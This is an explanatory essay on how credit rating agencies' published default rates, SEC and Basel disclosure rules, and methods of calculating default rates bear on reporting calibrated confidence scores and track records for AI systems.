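# What the disclosure of credit-rating default rates teaches about required confidence reporting for AI

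## Credit ratings, AI confidence scores and what calibration means

A credit rating is an opinion, expressed as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Credit rating agencies grade governments, banks, manufacturers and individual bonds. Investors use the grades to decide what to buy and what interest rate to accept, and regulators have used them to decide how much capital a financial firm must hold against its investments. Since June 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required registered agencies to publish how often borrowers in each grade later defaulted, meaning they failed to pay as promised.

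European Union law now requires some artificial intelligence companies to state how accurate their systems are, and many AI systems attach a probability to each answer. Rating agencies published their default records voluntarily for years before the law required it, and their experience is evidence of what this kind of disclosure achieves.

### What an agency sells, and to whom

The scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and the C grades to D, which stands for default. Plus and minus signs subdivide most of the grades, so AA- is one step above A+. The most important cutoff is BBB-, which Moody's writes as Baa3. As the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) explains, debt rated at or above this level is "investment grade", and anything lower is "high yield" or "junk". An agency may grade a borrower or a particular debt, and the two grades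 can differ. S&P Global Ratings, the largest agency, typically grades a company's junior debt lower than its senior debt because junior creditors are repaid after senior creditors in a bankruptcy.

Under the usual arrangement, called issuer-pays, the borrower pays for the grade on its own debt. According to the SEC (2025), this creates a conflict of interest because an agency may give a higher grade than the facts warrant to keep the client. Borrowers have good reason to buy grades because the written guidelines of many investment funds require them from particular agencies, often S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Those three accounted for 94% of the roughly 2.1 million ratings outstanding from registered agencies at the end of 2023. Some agencies sell subscriptions to investors instead. This also creates a conflict, since an influential subscriber may already hold a bond, or have bet against it, and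 stand to gain when its grade changes.

Registered agencies are called Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations, or NRSROs. The SEC introduced the title in 1975 so that it could use the agencies' ratings of bond quality to set how much capital brokers had to hold. It never defined the term, and the Congressional Research Service describes its approach in those years as "we know it when we see it". Congress created a formal registration system in 2006, the SEC began granting registrations in 2007, and ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024. Registration does not certify the quality of an agency's ratings. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and SEC staff tell users to assess the reliability of ratings for themselves, for which a published default record is the natural evidence.

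### How a pool of mortgages becomes bonds with different grades

Agencies also rate structured finance securities, which are built from pools of loans. Suppose a bank gathers 1,000 home loans of $100,000 each into a pool worth $100 million. It sells three classes of bond backed by the pool, called tranches: a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle one of $15 million and a junior one of $5 million. Homeowners' payments go to all three, but the junior tranche absorbs losses first, then the middle, then the senior. If defaults cost the pool $3 million, the junior investors bear all of it. If defaults cost $12 million, the junior tranche is worthless and the middle tranche loses $7 million. The senior investors lose money only if losses exceed $20 million.

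An agency might therefore grade the senior tranche AAA and the middle one BBB, although both are paid from the same mortgages. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that issuers typically structured 70% to 85% of a deal as AAA, whatever kind of loan backed it. AAA tranches appealed to investors partly because of regulation. An investor restricted to investment-grade holdings could not buy B-grade company loans but could buy an AAA tranche of a pool of them, which paid more interest than an AAA corporate bond.

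In the example, the senior grade depends on a single estimate, the chance that the pool loses more than a fifth of its value. If the bank recovers half of each defaulted loan, more than 400 of the 1,000 loans must default for that to happen. If each homeowner defaulted independently with a probability of 5%, this would almost never occur. But defaults are not independent when house prices fall everywhere at once, and in 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded more than 36,000 tranches, nearly a third of them AAA.

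### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast of this kind can be judged on its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination means ranking riskier cases above safer ones. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

A forecaster can rank borrowers perfectly by risk and still give probabilities that are far off. For example, a forecaster might give 80 borrowers a 1% chance of defaulting within a year and another 20 a 5% chance. If all 20 in the second group default and none of the 80 do, the ranking is perfect, because every borrower who defaulted was rated riskier than every borrower who did not. But the probabilities implied only about two defaults (80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.8), and there were 20.

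How much this error matters depends on what the user does with the forecast. A lender who only wants to turn away the riskiest fifth of applicants loses nothing, but one who accepts everybody and sets aside enough money for two defaults may go bankrupt. The opposite failure is also possible. A forecaster who had given each of the 100 borrowers a 20% chance of default would have been right about the total but no help in choosing between them.

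Agencies publish a measure of discrimination called the Gini ratio. It is 100% when every borrower that defaulted had a lower grade than every borrower that did not, and near zero when grades are assigned at random. S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) put the one-year ratio for companies worldwide at 89.4%. For US companies alone, S&P Global reported 86.2% in 2024, down from 89.4% the year before. These are good scores, but the forecaster above would have scored 100%, because the ratio uses only the order of the grades. It does not show whether one in a thousand or one in fifty borrowers with a given grade defaulted.

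### A ranking or a probability?

Rating agencies answer complaints about their calibration by saying that they never stated a probability. S&P Global Ratings (2009) described its grades as relative rankings and "not measures of absolute default probability", and judged its performance mainly by how well the grades had ordered the defaults. Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024) also states that a grade conveys no specific probability of default, even though Fitch publishes default histories, because those histories look backward and the future may differ materially.

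S&P went further and said that people misuse the statistics when they treat a grade's average default rate as the probability that a borrower in that grade will default. Its figures for companies from 1981 to 2008 lend some support to this complaint. The table shows them for each letter grade, without plus or minus, beside the economic conditions that S&P thinks a borrower with that grade should be able to survive.

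| Grade | Conditions a borrower should survive | Average one-year default rate | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | The Great Depression: output down 26.5%, unemployment near 25% | 0% | 0% |
| AA | Output down by up to 15%, unemployment up to 20% | 0.02% | 0.43% |
| A | Output down by up to 6%, unemployment up to 15% | 0.06% | 0.49% |
| BBB | Output down by up to 3%, unemployment at 10% | 0.28% | 1.40% |
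| BB | Output down by about 1%, unemployment at 8% | 0.89% | 3.06% |
| B | Output flat or down 0.5%, unemployment around 6% | 7.28% | 16.25% |
| CCC to C | None given | 22.67% | 44.55% |

Average default rates rise steadily from the highest grade to the lowest, as they should in a good ranking, but the rates in single years are much less regular. In 1991, 16.25% of the companies graded B defaulted. In 2007 none did, although a few graded BB, three steps safer, defaulted. A forecast of 7.28% for B companies would have been far off in both years.

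Still, the agencies' position is less clear-cut than their disclaimers suggest. The second column of the table is hard to reconcile with a pure ranking, in which B could mean anything worse than BB. S&P ties each letter to a level of hardship, and says it wants a letter to stand for roughly the same creditworthiness whether the borrower is a Japanese bank or a Wisconsin school district. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* likewise calls its grades opinions of relative risk, yet has a section on "idealized" probabilities of default. US rules now require every NRSRO to have procedures for assessing the probability that an issuer will default.

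Many users treat the letters as quantities. Insurers commonly use them to calculate how much capital they must hold, and tying a capital charge to a letter makes sense only if the letter stands for a roughly fixed amount of risk. S&P's warning against reading average default rates as probabilities suggests that some users were doing so.

How this disagreement is resolved determines what a published track record can prove. Within five years, 0.34% of the companies that S&P Global graded AAA defaulted, compared with 3.49% of the structured finance issues with the same grade. An investor who took AAA to mean one level of risk would call that a tenfold error. By the agency's standard, it need not be an error, provided that AAA tranches defaulted less often than AA tranches and AAA companies less often than AA companies. The gap can also run the other way. In S&P's one-year figures up to 2008,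 B-grade structured finance defaulted at an average rate of 2.18%, compared with 7.28% for companies. S&P expects similar grades in different markets to show similar default rates only over several economic cycles, so a fair test is decades away.

Testing calibration requires a predicted default rate, and the agencies decline to supply one. An outsider can use the historical average instead, but would then partly be testing their own assumption. Fitch acknowledges a similar problem with its national scales, which compare borrowers only within one country. It warns that default studies of these grades have limited value because a grade does not represent a fixed amount of risk over time.

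Even if agencies did publish probabilities, those for the highest grades would also be hard to check. S&P counted no one-year defaults among AAA companies in 28 years. Suppose there had been 100 such companies each year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of defaulting within the year. There would still have been about a one in four chance of seeing no defaults in the whole period, so the record cannot distinguish a very safe grade from one that is only quite safe.

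### Three kinds of figure for an AI system

AI systems usually do come with a stated number. Suppose a system reads chest X-rays and flags suspected cancer, a use in which a mistake can be fatal. Its provider, the organisation that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, tests it on 1,000 X-rays with known diagnoses. The system gets 900 right, so the provider states an accuracy of 90%. This declared accuracy is a single figure for the whole system.

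A doctor at the deployer, the hospital that uses the system, sees a different figure. Each verdict comes with a confidence score, which is the probability that this particular verdict is correct. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives the standard test for such scores, which is that roughly 90% of the statements to which a system assigns a probability of about 90% should be true.

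A system's declared accuracy does not show whether its confidence scores are calibrated. Suppose one system reads 1,000 X-rays and attaches a score of 90% to every verdict. It is right 900 times, so its scores are calibrated, but they don't help the doctor tell a doubtful X-ray from a clear one. A second system also gets 900 right but attaches 99% to every verdict. Its provider can truthfully declare the same accuracy, but the scores imply 10 mistakes and there are 100. A better design might attach 98% to 800 X-rays and 58% to the other 200, and get 784 and 116 of them right. The total is still 900, but the doctor now knows which 200 to look at again. The provider could also have the system abstain on those 200 and pass them to a person. Critch and Krueger similarly suggest using calibrated scores to trigger more human oversight when confidence is low.

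The third figure is the record in use, which is how often the verdicts, and the scores attached to them, proved right on the hospital's own patients. It can be worse than the test results without anyone having lied, because the hospital may have older scanners or sicker patients than the provider's test did. Gathering the record takes work, because somebody has to follow up with the patients and find out who had cancer. For a system that screens job applicants, the record may be impossible to complete, since the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

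Critch and Krueger illustrate the value of a track record with two salesmen. Bob offers an investment that he says has a 99% chance of doubling, but of the many he has sold with a claimed chance above 95%, only 65% doubled. Charlie also claims 99%, but he has no track record and turns out to have done hardly any research. A sensible buyer believes neither of them, but she can use Bob's record to measure how far off his figures have been. A newly released AI system, like Charlie, has no track record. A rating agency, like Bob, has one, covering decades of outcomes, but its ratings have not been explicit probabilities.

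Lawmakers can require a company to state its confidence in its predictions, to publish how those predictions turned out, or both. Publishing the results might make stated confidence more reliable if customers leave forecasters with bad records, or if forecasters correct themselves once outsiders can check. It might change very little if the record covers the wrong cases or its readers have no reason to act. Rating agencies in the United States have had to publish their track records since 2007, so their experience can help show when compulsory publication has this effect.

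## What rating agencies had to publish before the 2008 crisis

Rating agencies in the United States could choose whether to publish how their ratings had performed until June 2007, when a disclosure requirement took effect. International regulators had begun to expect this disclosure in 2004, and Congress made it a condition of registration in 2006. Bank supervisors were meanwhile using default rates to decide how much an agency's ratings should count when a bank calculates how much capital it needs.

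### Voluntary default studies

The large agencies compiled reports showing what share of borrowers in each grade had defaulted and what share the agency had downgraded. The SEC (2007) called such reports typical of the industry when it issued its first disclosure rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, built default benchmarks for its Basel II agreement from data the major agencies had already published. These benchmarks included 20-year averages of three-year default rates. Following 20 yearly cohorts for three years each takes 22 years, so the public record must have gone back to about the early 1980s.

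Each agency chose what to put in its default study. No US disclosure rule specified which ratings to cover, what to count as a default or how long to follow a cohort. An agency that had done badly in one market could leave that market out. Agencies still had a commercial reason to publish, because they needed evidence that their ratings were worth buying. But they had the least reason to publish when their record was bad, which is when investors most needed to see it.

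An agency also did not have to publish figures on its accuracy to become an NRSRO. Until 2007, SEC staff granted the title by letter, partly because the main users of ratings across the country considered the agency credible and reliable.

### The international code of 2004

The first formal expectation came from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are national market regulators. It published general principles for rating agencies in September 2003, and several agencies then suggested more detailed guidance. After consulting agencies, borrowers and investors, IOSCO (2004) released a code on 23 December 2004.

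Under IOSCO's *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2004), agencies should use rigorous methods and, where possible, produce ratings that allow some objective validation against historical experience. They should publish what each grade means and how they define default. Where possible, they should also publish each grade's historical default rates so that outsiders can judge how it has performed.

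The IOSCO code was not law. IOSCO expected agencies to write their own codes, disclose how those codes dealt with each IOSCO provision, and explain any departure, so that investors and regulators could judge for themselves and react. An agency that published no default rates would have had to give a reason, but unless a national regulator wrote the provision into its own rules, the only penalty for a poor reason was lost business. Because issuers paid for the ratings, most of the investors reading the explanation were not the agency's customers. By 2007 a number of agencies had adopted the code, though smaller ones varied in how they applied it.

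### The 2006 Act and the first Exhibit 1

Congress turned the expectation into a legal duty with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act, which became law on 29 September 2006. Congress wanted to improve ratings by encouraging accountability, transparency and competition. There was little competition at the time. According to a Senate report that the SEC cited, the two largest agencies earned about 80% of the industry's revenue and rated more than 99% of publicly traded debt and preferred stock in the United States.

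Only agencies that wanted to register as nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs) had to publish performance statistics. Others could keep rating bonds, but their ratings would not count under the many laws and rules that refer to NRSROs. An agency had to submit statistics covering short, medium and long periods when it applied, and publish them once registered. Congress did not specify which statistics to use and gave the SEC 270 days to write detailed rules. The SEC proposed them in February 2007 and published the final version on 18 June.

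Agencies apply for registration on Form NRSRO and report their performance statistics in its Exhibit 1. In the 2007 version, an agency had to give historical default and downgrade rates for each of its grades, up to the end of the latest calendar year. It also had to define the grades and explain how it calculated the rates. Suppose 100 companies start a year at BBB, and by the end of the year 4 have lower grades, 3 have higher grades and 1 has defaulted. The agency would report a downgrade rate of 4% and a default rate of 1%, but would not have to mention the upgrades.

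The 2007 form did not define how long a "short-term", "mid-term" or "long-term" period was. The SEC's *Form NRSRO* (2009) was the first to require figures over one, three and ten years. It also required transition rates, which cover both upgrades and downgrades, and separate figures for each class of rating. Under the 2007 form, an agency could have reported a single set of default rates that mixed companies with mortgage securities, and the average could have hidden poor results in one market.

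Checks on the figures were light. Agencies had to give enough detail to allow verification, and the chief executive or president had to certify that the form was accurate "in all significant respects". The SEC added those words after S&P and Moody's objected that an executive might otherwise have to answer for trivial errors. Agencies had to have an independent accountant audit their annual financial statements, but not their default rates.

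### Why the SEC set no standard method

The SEC regarded default and downgrade rates as important indicators of how well an agency assesses creditworthiness. It expected investors to use these rates to evaluate agencies, and to use the explanations of method to compare agencies.

The SEC also needed the definitions of the grades to apply its own rules. Under one of them, a broker calculating its capital could deduct less from the value of a bond if at least two NRSROs placed the bond in one of their four highest categories. The rule was based on a scale of at least eight categories, with the top four being investment grade. On a five-category scale, the top four might include junk bonds.

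The SEC had asked the public whether it should require agencies to calculate their figures using standard inputs, time periods and measures. Of the fourteen letters that addressed the question, three supported standard measures because they would make agencies easier to compare. These came from the Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, the Japan Credit Rating Agency, and an individual.

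The opponents of standard measures included S&P, Moody's, two smaller agencies (A.M. Best and Japan's Rating and Investment Information) and the American Securitization Forum, a trade group for structured finance. They argued that such measures were impractical because agencies use different rating methods and definitions of default, and warned that the measures could interfere with how agencies decide on ratings.

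Differences in how agencies define default make it harder to put their figures on a common basis, but without one, investors who compare the published figures may be misled. The worry about interference is more serious. An agency that knows the official test counts defaults within three years has a reason to grade for that test and give less weight to later risks. Most of the named opponents were agencies whose own records would have been easier to compare under a common measure, although the Japan Credit Rating Agency's support shows that the industry was not united.

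The SEC decided it was "not prepared to prescribe standard metrics at this time" and said it would keep studying the question. It also took no action on its idea of comparing ratings with the market prices of the bonds. A bond's price can fall well before the borrower misses a payment, so this measure might have given earlier warning than a default rate, but it might also have reacted to market scares that did not lead to defaults.

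### How bank supervisors test an agency's grades

The Basel Committee had already chosen a common measure for its own purposes. Under the simpler of Basel II's approaches to credit risk, a bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight that depended on the borrower's grade, and held capital worth at least 8% of the result. A $100 million loan to a company graded AA had a weight of 20%, so the bank needed $1.6 million of capital. For a company graded A, the weight was 50% and the bank needed $4 million.

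An AA from one agency may be riskier than an AA from another, so national supervisors have to decide which risk weight to assign to each of an agency's grades, a step called mapping. The Basel Committee recommends that they use the three-year cumulative default rate, the share of a cohort that defaults within three years.

For each grade, the supervisor first averages the agency's three-year default rate over ten yearly cohorts and compares the average with a reference rate drawn from the major agencies' combined experience. The reference rate is guidance, and the agency does not have to match it. The supervisor then compares the agency's two most recent three-year rates with a "monitoring" level and a higher "trigger" level.

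| Grade | Long-run reference rate | Monitoring level | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA | 0.10% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| A | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| BBB | 1.00% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| BB | 7.50% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| B | 20.00% | 28.6% | 35.0% |

Suppose an agency has 1,000 companies graded A. At the reference rate, two or three of them would default within three years. If 11 default, the rate is above the monitoring level, and the supervisor should ask the agency why. The grade normally keeps its risk weight unless the supervisor concludes that the agency's standards have weakened.

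If 14 default, the rate is above the trigger level, and the supervisor should presume that the agency's standards are too weak or badly applied. If the rate stays above that level for two consecutive years, the supervisor should move the grade to a less favourable risk category, and banks will need more capital for the same loans. The grade can return to its original category if the three-year rate stays below the monitoring level for two consecutive years.

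Two consecutive breaches are weaker evidence than breaches in two separate periods would be, because the periods overlap. A cohort formed in January 2004 runs to the end of 2006, and the next runs from January 2005 to the end of 2007. One very bad year, such as 2006, could push both over the trigger level. The test is also slow, since the second full rate is not available until four years after the first cohort is formed from the agency's grades.

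Even after two breaches of the trigger level, supervisors may leave the risk weight unchanged if they decide that something other than weak standards caused the defaults, such as a natural disaster. They may then encourage banks to hold extra capital temporarily. The Basel Committee adds that when several agencies breach the trigger level at once, the cause may be a temporary market shock rather than looser standards. Supervisors should still check whether standards have loosened, but this guidance makes it easier to excuse agencies that have all made the same mistake.

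The Committee set the benchmarks by simulation, using the agencies' published default data. It derived the monitoring level from the 99th percentile of the simulated outcomes and the trigger level from the 99.9th. If the simulations were realistic, an agency with sound standards would exceed the monitoring level by chance about 1% of the time and the trigger level about 0.1% of the time.

This leaves a wide margin for the safest grades. The trigger level is twelve times the reference rate for AAA and AA, but less than twice the reference rate for B. Borrowers rated AAA or AA could default at seven times the reference rate without reaching even the monitoring level, although the excess would eventually raise the ten-year average.

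An agency with less than ten years of data cannot supply that average. Supervisors may instead ask it to predict each grade's long-run default rate, and hold it to that prediction. A new agency may therefore have to make the kind of forecast that established agencies decline to make.

### The EU's binding version

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/1799* made the Basel method binding law. It keeps the monitoring and trigger levels but replaces the single reference rates with bands. A long-run default rate of up to 0.16% falls in the safest of six steps, 0.17% to 0.54% in the second, and 0.55% to 2.39% in the third. Regulators can then adjust the result using other evidence, such as how the agency describes the grade.

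The regulation also settles the definition of default, which the Basel text left for supervisors to consider case by case. Four events count:

- a bankruptcy likely to disrupt payments
- a missed or late payment, after any contractual grace period
- a debt exchange under distress that gives investors less than the original promise
- a significant form of regulatory supervision because of the borrower's financial condition

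If the agency withdraws a rating during the three years and there has been no default, that rating counts as half a borrower. The calculation uses only ratings of companies as a whole. It leaves out ratings of individual bonds, because they would give extra weight to companies with many bonds, and public-sector ratings, because governments and public bodies rarely default. No part of the mapping covers structured finance.

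According to the European Commission, mapping must identify "the absolute levels of the risk" in each grade as well as the differences between grades. The agencies resist interpreting ratings as absolute levels of risk. At least for companies, the regulation also weakens their 2007 claim that differing definitions make a common measure impractical.

EU bodies disagreed about how to treat small agencies. Under the default-rate test, an agency should have roughly 1,000 borrowers in the safest step before supervisors rely on its short-run rate. With only 50 borrowers, a single default would produce a rate of 2%, well above the trigger level. The EU's financial supervisory authorities wanted stricter treatment, after three years, for agencies that still had too few ratings. The Commission removed this rule from the draft, arguing that it would penalise newcomers whatever the quality of their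 ratings, in a market that three agencies already dominated.

Outside the EU, the benchmarks remain advisory. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) republished them with the same figures, still as guidance for supervisors.

### Too late for the mortgage crisis

The SEC voted to adopt its disclosure rules for rating agencies in May 2007, when the US mortgage market was already failing. New Century Financial, one of the largest lenders to US homebuyers with poor credit, had filed for bankruptcy the month before.

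Agencies that already had the NRSRO title could keep it while the SEC considered their applications, and did not have to publish Exhibit 1 until ten business days after registration. The SEC had 90 days to grant an application or open proceedings, so even an agency that applied on 18 June might have published nothing under the new rules until the end of September, or later if it agreed to a longer review. By then, Moody's had seen a "significant deterioration in credit market activity" in August and September, according to results published in elEconomista (2007).

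The first exhibits also contained old figures, because they had to cover results only up to 31 December 2006. Agencies had to update them once a year, within 90 days of the year's end, so they did not have to publish default rates for 2007 until the spring of 2008. That was the only annual update required before the credit markets collapsed, which Moody's dates to the middle of that September. The full three-year rates for the Basel test would have come even later, at the end of 2008 for borrowers graded in January 2006 and at the end of 2009 for those graded in January 2007.

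Compulsory disclosure came too late to prevent the crisis, because investors had already bought most of the mortgage securities that later failed. An earlier law might not have prevented it either, since the agencies had published default rates for decades and the 2007 form required little that they did not already produce. The crisis is therefore evidence about the default rates that agencies published voluntarily, which investors could have consulted before they bought.

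## How a default rate is calculated and how the choices change it

A default rate is the number of borrowers in a cohort that defaulted divided by the total number in the cohort. Agencies with identical records can publish very different rates if they make different decisions about which borrowers belong in the cohort and which of them defaulted. The SEC's 2009 form left most of these decisions to the agencies.

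### Choosing the cohort and the starting grade

An agency calculates default rates from a dated list of rating changes and defaults. The grade a default counts against depends on when the agency forms its cohorts and how long it follows them. *Measuring Corporate Default Rates* (2006), by Hamilton and Cantor of Moody's, illustrates this with LTV Steel. Moody's first rated the company A in 1970 and began downgrading it in 1982, and LTV defaulted in July 1986. With cohorts formed each 1 January, the one-year default rate counts the default only against B3, the low grade LTV held at the start of 1986. The ten-year rate also counts it against A, in every cohort from 1977 to 1982. LTV held three other grades during parts of 1982 and 1985, but none of them on a 1 January, so annual cohorts miss them. Monthly cohorts include them, and Moody's switched to monthly cohorts for its averages in its 2005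 default study.

An agency can instead group borrowers by the first rating they ever received, and the SEC's form asked for defaults on this basis. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the 2009 filings of all ten registered agencies. GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2010) points out that a first rating may be decades old. When a company that started at AAA thirty years ago declines slowly and defaults, investors want to know what grade it held shortly before the default. First ratings are more useful for structured finance, where securities rarely last that long.

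The agency also has to decide whether to count borrowers or dollars. Vazza and Kraemer (2014), in *Default, Transition, and Recovery*, counted 81 companies worldwide that defaulted in 2013, owing a total of $97.3 billion. One Texas power company owed nearly a third of that. Agencies usually give each company equal weight, because a B rating should mean the same chance of default whether the company owes $200 million or $2 billion. An investor who wants to know how much money bondholders had at stake needs the dollar figure.

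### Reading a transition matrix

Agencies report the results for all their grades in a transition matrix. Each row is a cohort, and each column is a status its members could have at the end of the period. These three rows come from a hypothetical one-year matrix in GAO's review.

| Grade on 1 January | AA | A | BBB | BB | B | CCC or CC | Default | Withdrawn | Cohort size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
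| A | 1.3% | 91.3% | 6.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 1,181 |
| BBB | 0.2% | 3.6% | 90.4% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1,266 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 83.2% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 541 |

Each cell is the number of borrowers that made that move, divided by the size of the cohort. Of the 1,266 borrowers that began the year at BBB, 90.4% were still there at the end and 5.0%, or about 63, had fallen to BB. The default rate of 0.1% represents a single default. The share that kept the same grade measures stability, which should be greater for higher grades, as it is here.

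A matrix like this compares only two dates. If a company falls from A to BBB in June and to BB by December, the matrix records one move, from A to BB. *Estimating Probabilities of Default* (Schuermann and Hanson, 2004) compared this cohort method with one that uses every move, applying both to S&P's ratings of US companies from 1981 to 2002. The second method divides the number of moves from one grade to another by the total time companies spent in the starting grade, then converts the results into probabilities. No company that began a year at AAA defaulted during that year, so the cohort method put the probability of default at zero. The second method put it at 0.0002%, because AAA companies sometimes fall to grades from which other companies default.

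### What counts as a default

Agencies treat bankruptcy and missed payments as defaults, but their definitions differ. Egan-Jones' *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) treats a late payment as a default even within the contractual grace period, unless the agency expects the borrower to pay before it ends. JCR (2009), a Japanese agency, counts a default when the borrower cannot pay "as agreed originally" and also counts insolvency proceedings.

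Distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gives its lenders less than it promised, make a bigger difference. They accounted for about 20% of the defaults that Vazza and Kraemer counted in 2013. According to Moody's data in Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have 'deferred' private credit stress* (2026), about 65% of corporate defaults in 2025 were distressed restructurings, a category that includes such exchanges. For private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies), the estimated default rate was 1.6% without distressed exchanges and 4.7% with them.

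Some borrowers default more than once, so counting defaults gives a higher rate than counting the borrowers who defaulted. The Star's *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (2026) reported that Fitch had monitored 302 companies with private loans in 2025 and recorded 38 defaults by 28 of them. Dividing 28 by 302 gives about 9.3%, close to Fitch's published rate, while dividing 38 by 302 gives 12.6%.

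### Borrowers whose ratings the agency withdraws

Agencies regularly stop rating a borrower before the period ends. Of the 3,275 companies whose ratings Moody's withdrew between 1980 and 2005, 76% had repaid, converted or otherwise retired their rated bonds. Another 2% lost their ratings for business reasons, such as no longer paying for the rating or supplying information. Moody's did not know the reason for 21%. A company that repaid its bonds with a private bank loan can still default without the agency hearing of it.

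Suppose 100 borrowers hold a BBB rating on 1 January. During the period, the agency withdraws 25 of the ratings. Three borrowers default while the agency still rates them, and two more default after it has withdrawn their ratings. The agency could publish any of these rates:

| Calculation | Default rate | What has to be true for it to measure the risk of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/100 | 3% | No borrower defaulted after its rating was gone |
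| 3/75 | 4% | The 25 borrowers were as likely to default as the other 75 |
| 5/100 | 5% | The agency found every later default |

The first condition is false in this example, since two borrowers defaulted later. An agency that doesn't follow borrowers after withdrawal would not know that and would publish 3% in good faith. The 3% is still correct as a narrower measure, the share of the 100 borrowers that defaulted while they had a rating.

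The second calculation, called withdrawal-adjusted, does not require following the 25 borrowers. It removes them from the cohort and uses the default rate among the other 75 as an estimate of theirs. Three of the 75 defaulted, or 4%, which implies one default among the 25. Two of the 25 actually defaulted, or 8%, so the adjusted figure is too low. If none of them had defaulted, it would have been too high.

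Calculating the 5% rate requires no assumption about the missing borrowers, but the agency must be able to trace them all. The rate may also overstate the risk to bondholders, who lost nothing if the two borrowers repaid their bonds before the agency withdrew the ratings and later defaulted on bank loans.

Moody's uses a fourth calculation. Like the EU's mapping rules, it counts a withdrawn rating as half a borrower, assuming the borrower was at risk of a recorded default for half the year. Applying this to the whole period in the example gives 3/87.5, or 3.4%.

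### How the gap grows over ten years

Over several years, most agencies build the rate up one year at a time. The default rate in year t is

d(t) = x(t) / n(t)

where x(t) is the number of defaults in that year and n(t) is the number of borrowers still at risk. The cumulative rate over T years is

D(T) = 1 − (1 − d(1)) × (1 − d(2)) × … × (1 − d(T))

A default rate over several years is 1 minus the product of the yearly survival rates. Each survival rate is the share of borrowers who began that year and got through it without defaulting. If 2% default in the first year and 3% of the survivors default in the second, the two-year rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.94%.

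The two main methods differ only in n(t). In the unadjusted method, n(t) is the original cohort minus earlier defaults. Moody's adjusted method also subtracts earlier withdrawals and half of the current year's withdrawals.

Hamilton and Cantor calculated both rates for the 519 companies that Moody's rated B in January 1996. Over ten years, 121 of them defaulted and Moody's withdrew the ratings of 322. The unadjusted default rate was 23.31% (121/519), and the adjusted rate was 42.26%. The cruder adjustment from the BBB example, which removes all 322 companies from the start, would give 61% (121/197).

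Adjustment hardly matters over short periods. In Moody's averages for 1970 to 2005, the one-year default rate for Baa, its equivalent of BBB, was 0.18% with or without adjustment, but the ten-year rate was 2.87% unadjusted and 4.89% adjusted. If the agency finds all the later defaults, the unadjusted rate can be higher, as it is in the BBB example, at 5%. Dev, introducing the journal version of the Moody's paper, wrote that adjusted rates are never smaller than unadjusted ones and that the gap widens with time, which is true when few later defaults come to light.

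### Are borrowers with withdrawn ratings riskier?

The adjusted method is accurate only if withdrawals are unrelated to default risk, and they may not be. A company in trouble may lose access to the bond market and have to borrow privately, while a thriving one may pay off its bonds and no longer need a rating.

Hamilton and Cantor tested indirectly whether agencies were dropping companies that were about to fail, since nobody can observe every default after withdrawal. If agencies were doing this, withdrawals should be more common after downgrades. At Moody's they were only slightly more common, with 7.02% of companies losing their rating in the year after a downgrade, compared with 6.79% after an upgrade. A separate Moody's KMV estimate of default risk also followed much the same path for 206 companies around the time of withdrawal as for 5,371 companies that kept their ratings.

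Their last test is less reassuring. They compared companies whose ratings Moody's withdrew with companies that started at the same grade and kept their ratings. After five years, the two groups had the same average rating for 9 of the 19 starting grades. For the other ten, the group with withdrawals was lower, usually by one notch. They considered these differences small. But all ten were in the same direction, so the companies with withdrawn ratings may have been slightly riskier, in which case even the adjusted default rate is a little too low. In the journal version, *Adjusting corporate default rates for rating withdrawals*, Cantor and Hamilton again concluded that the data supported their assumption.

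The number of defaults that agencies find after withdrawing a rating varies widely. Among 1,201 companies that had both defaulted and lost their Moody's rating since 1980, only 5% of the known defaults came after the withdrawal. *Corporate Default and Recovery Rates, 1920-2006* (Hamilton, Ou and colleagues, 2007) lists 30 defaults in 2006 by companies that Moody's rated, or 33 including those whose ratings it had withdrawn before the year began. S&P counted 81 defaulters for 2013, of which 13 had begun the year with withdrawn ratings. Those 13 did not affect that year's default rate, which covered only companies with a rating on 1 January.

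### One cohort or an average of many

Default rates in the low grades vary widely from year to year. Among companies that S&P rated B+, B or B-, 10.80% defaulted in 2009 and 1.60% in 2013. An agency that publishes only its latest cohort can therefore appear to have improved a lot when its ratings are no better.

Averaging default rates across many cohorts smooths out the effect of economic conditions in any one year, which makes the result a better guide to a future whose conditions are unknown. It also requires choosing how to weight the cohorts. Suppose 10 of 100 borrowers default in one year and 10 of 400 in the next. The simple average of the two rates is 6.25%, while dividing all 20 defaults by all 500 borrowers gives a weighted average of 4%. The weighted average gives more weight to years with more borrowers, which are usually the recent ones. For companies S&P rated B from 1981 to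 2013, the simple average was 4.61% and the weighted average was 4.11%.

A cohort formed two years ago has no three-year default rate yet. An agency can leave that cohort out, or average the default rates across cohorts separately for each year of life, as Moody's does. In an average for 2003 to 2005, the 2005 cohort contributes to the first-year rate, the 2004 cohort to the first two, and only the 2003 cohort to all three.

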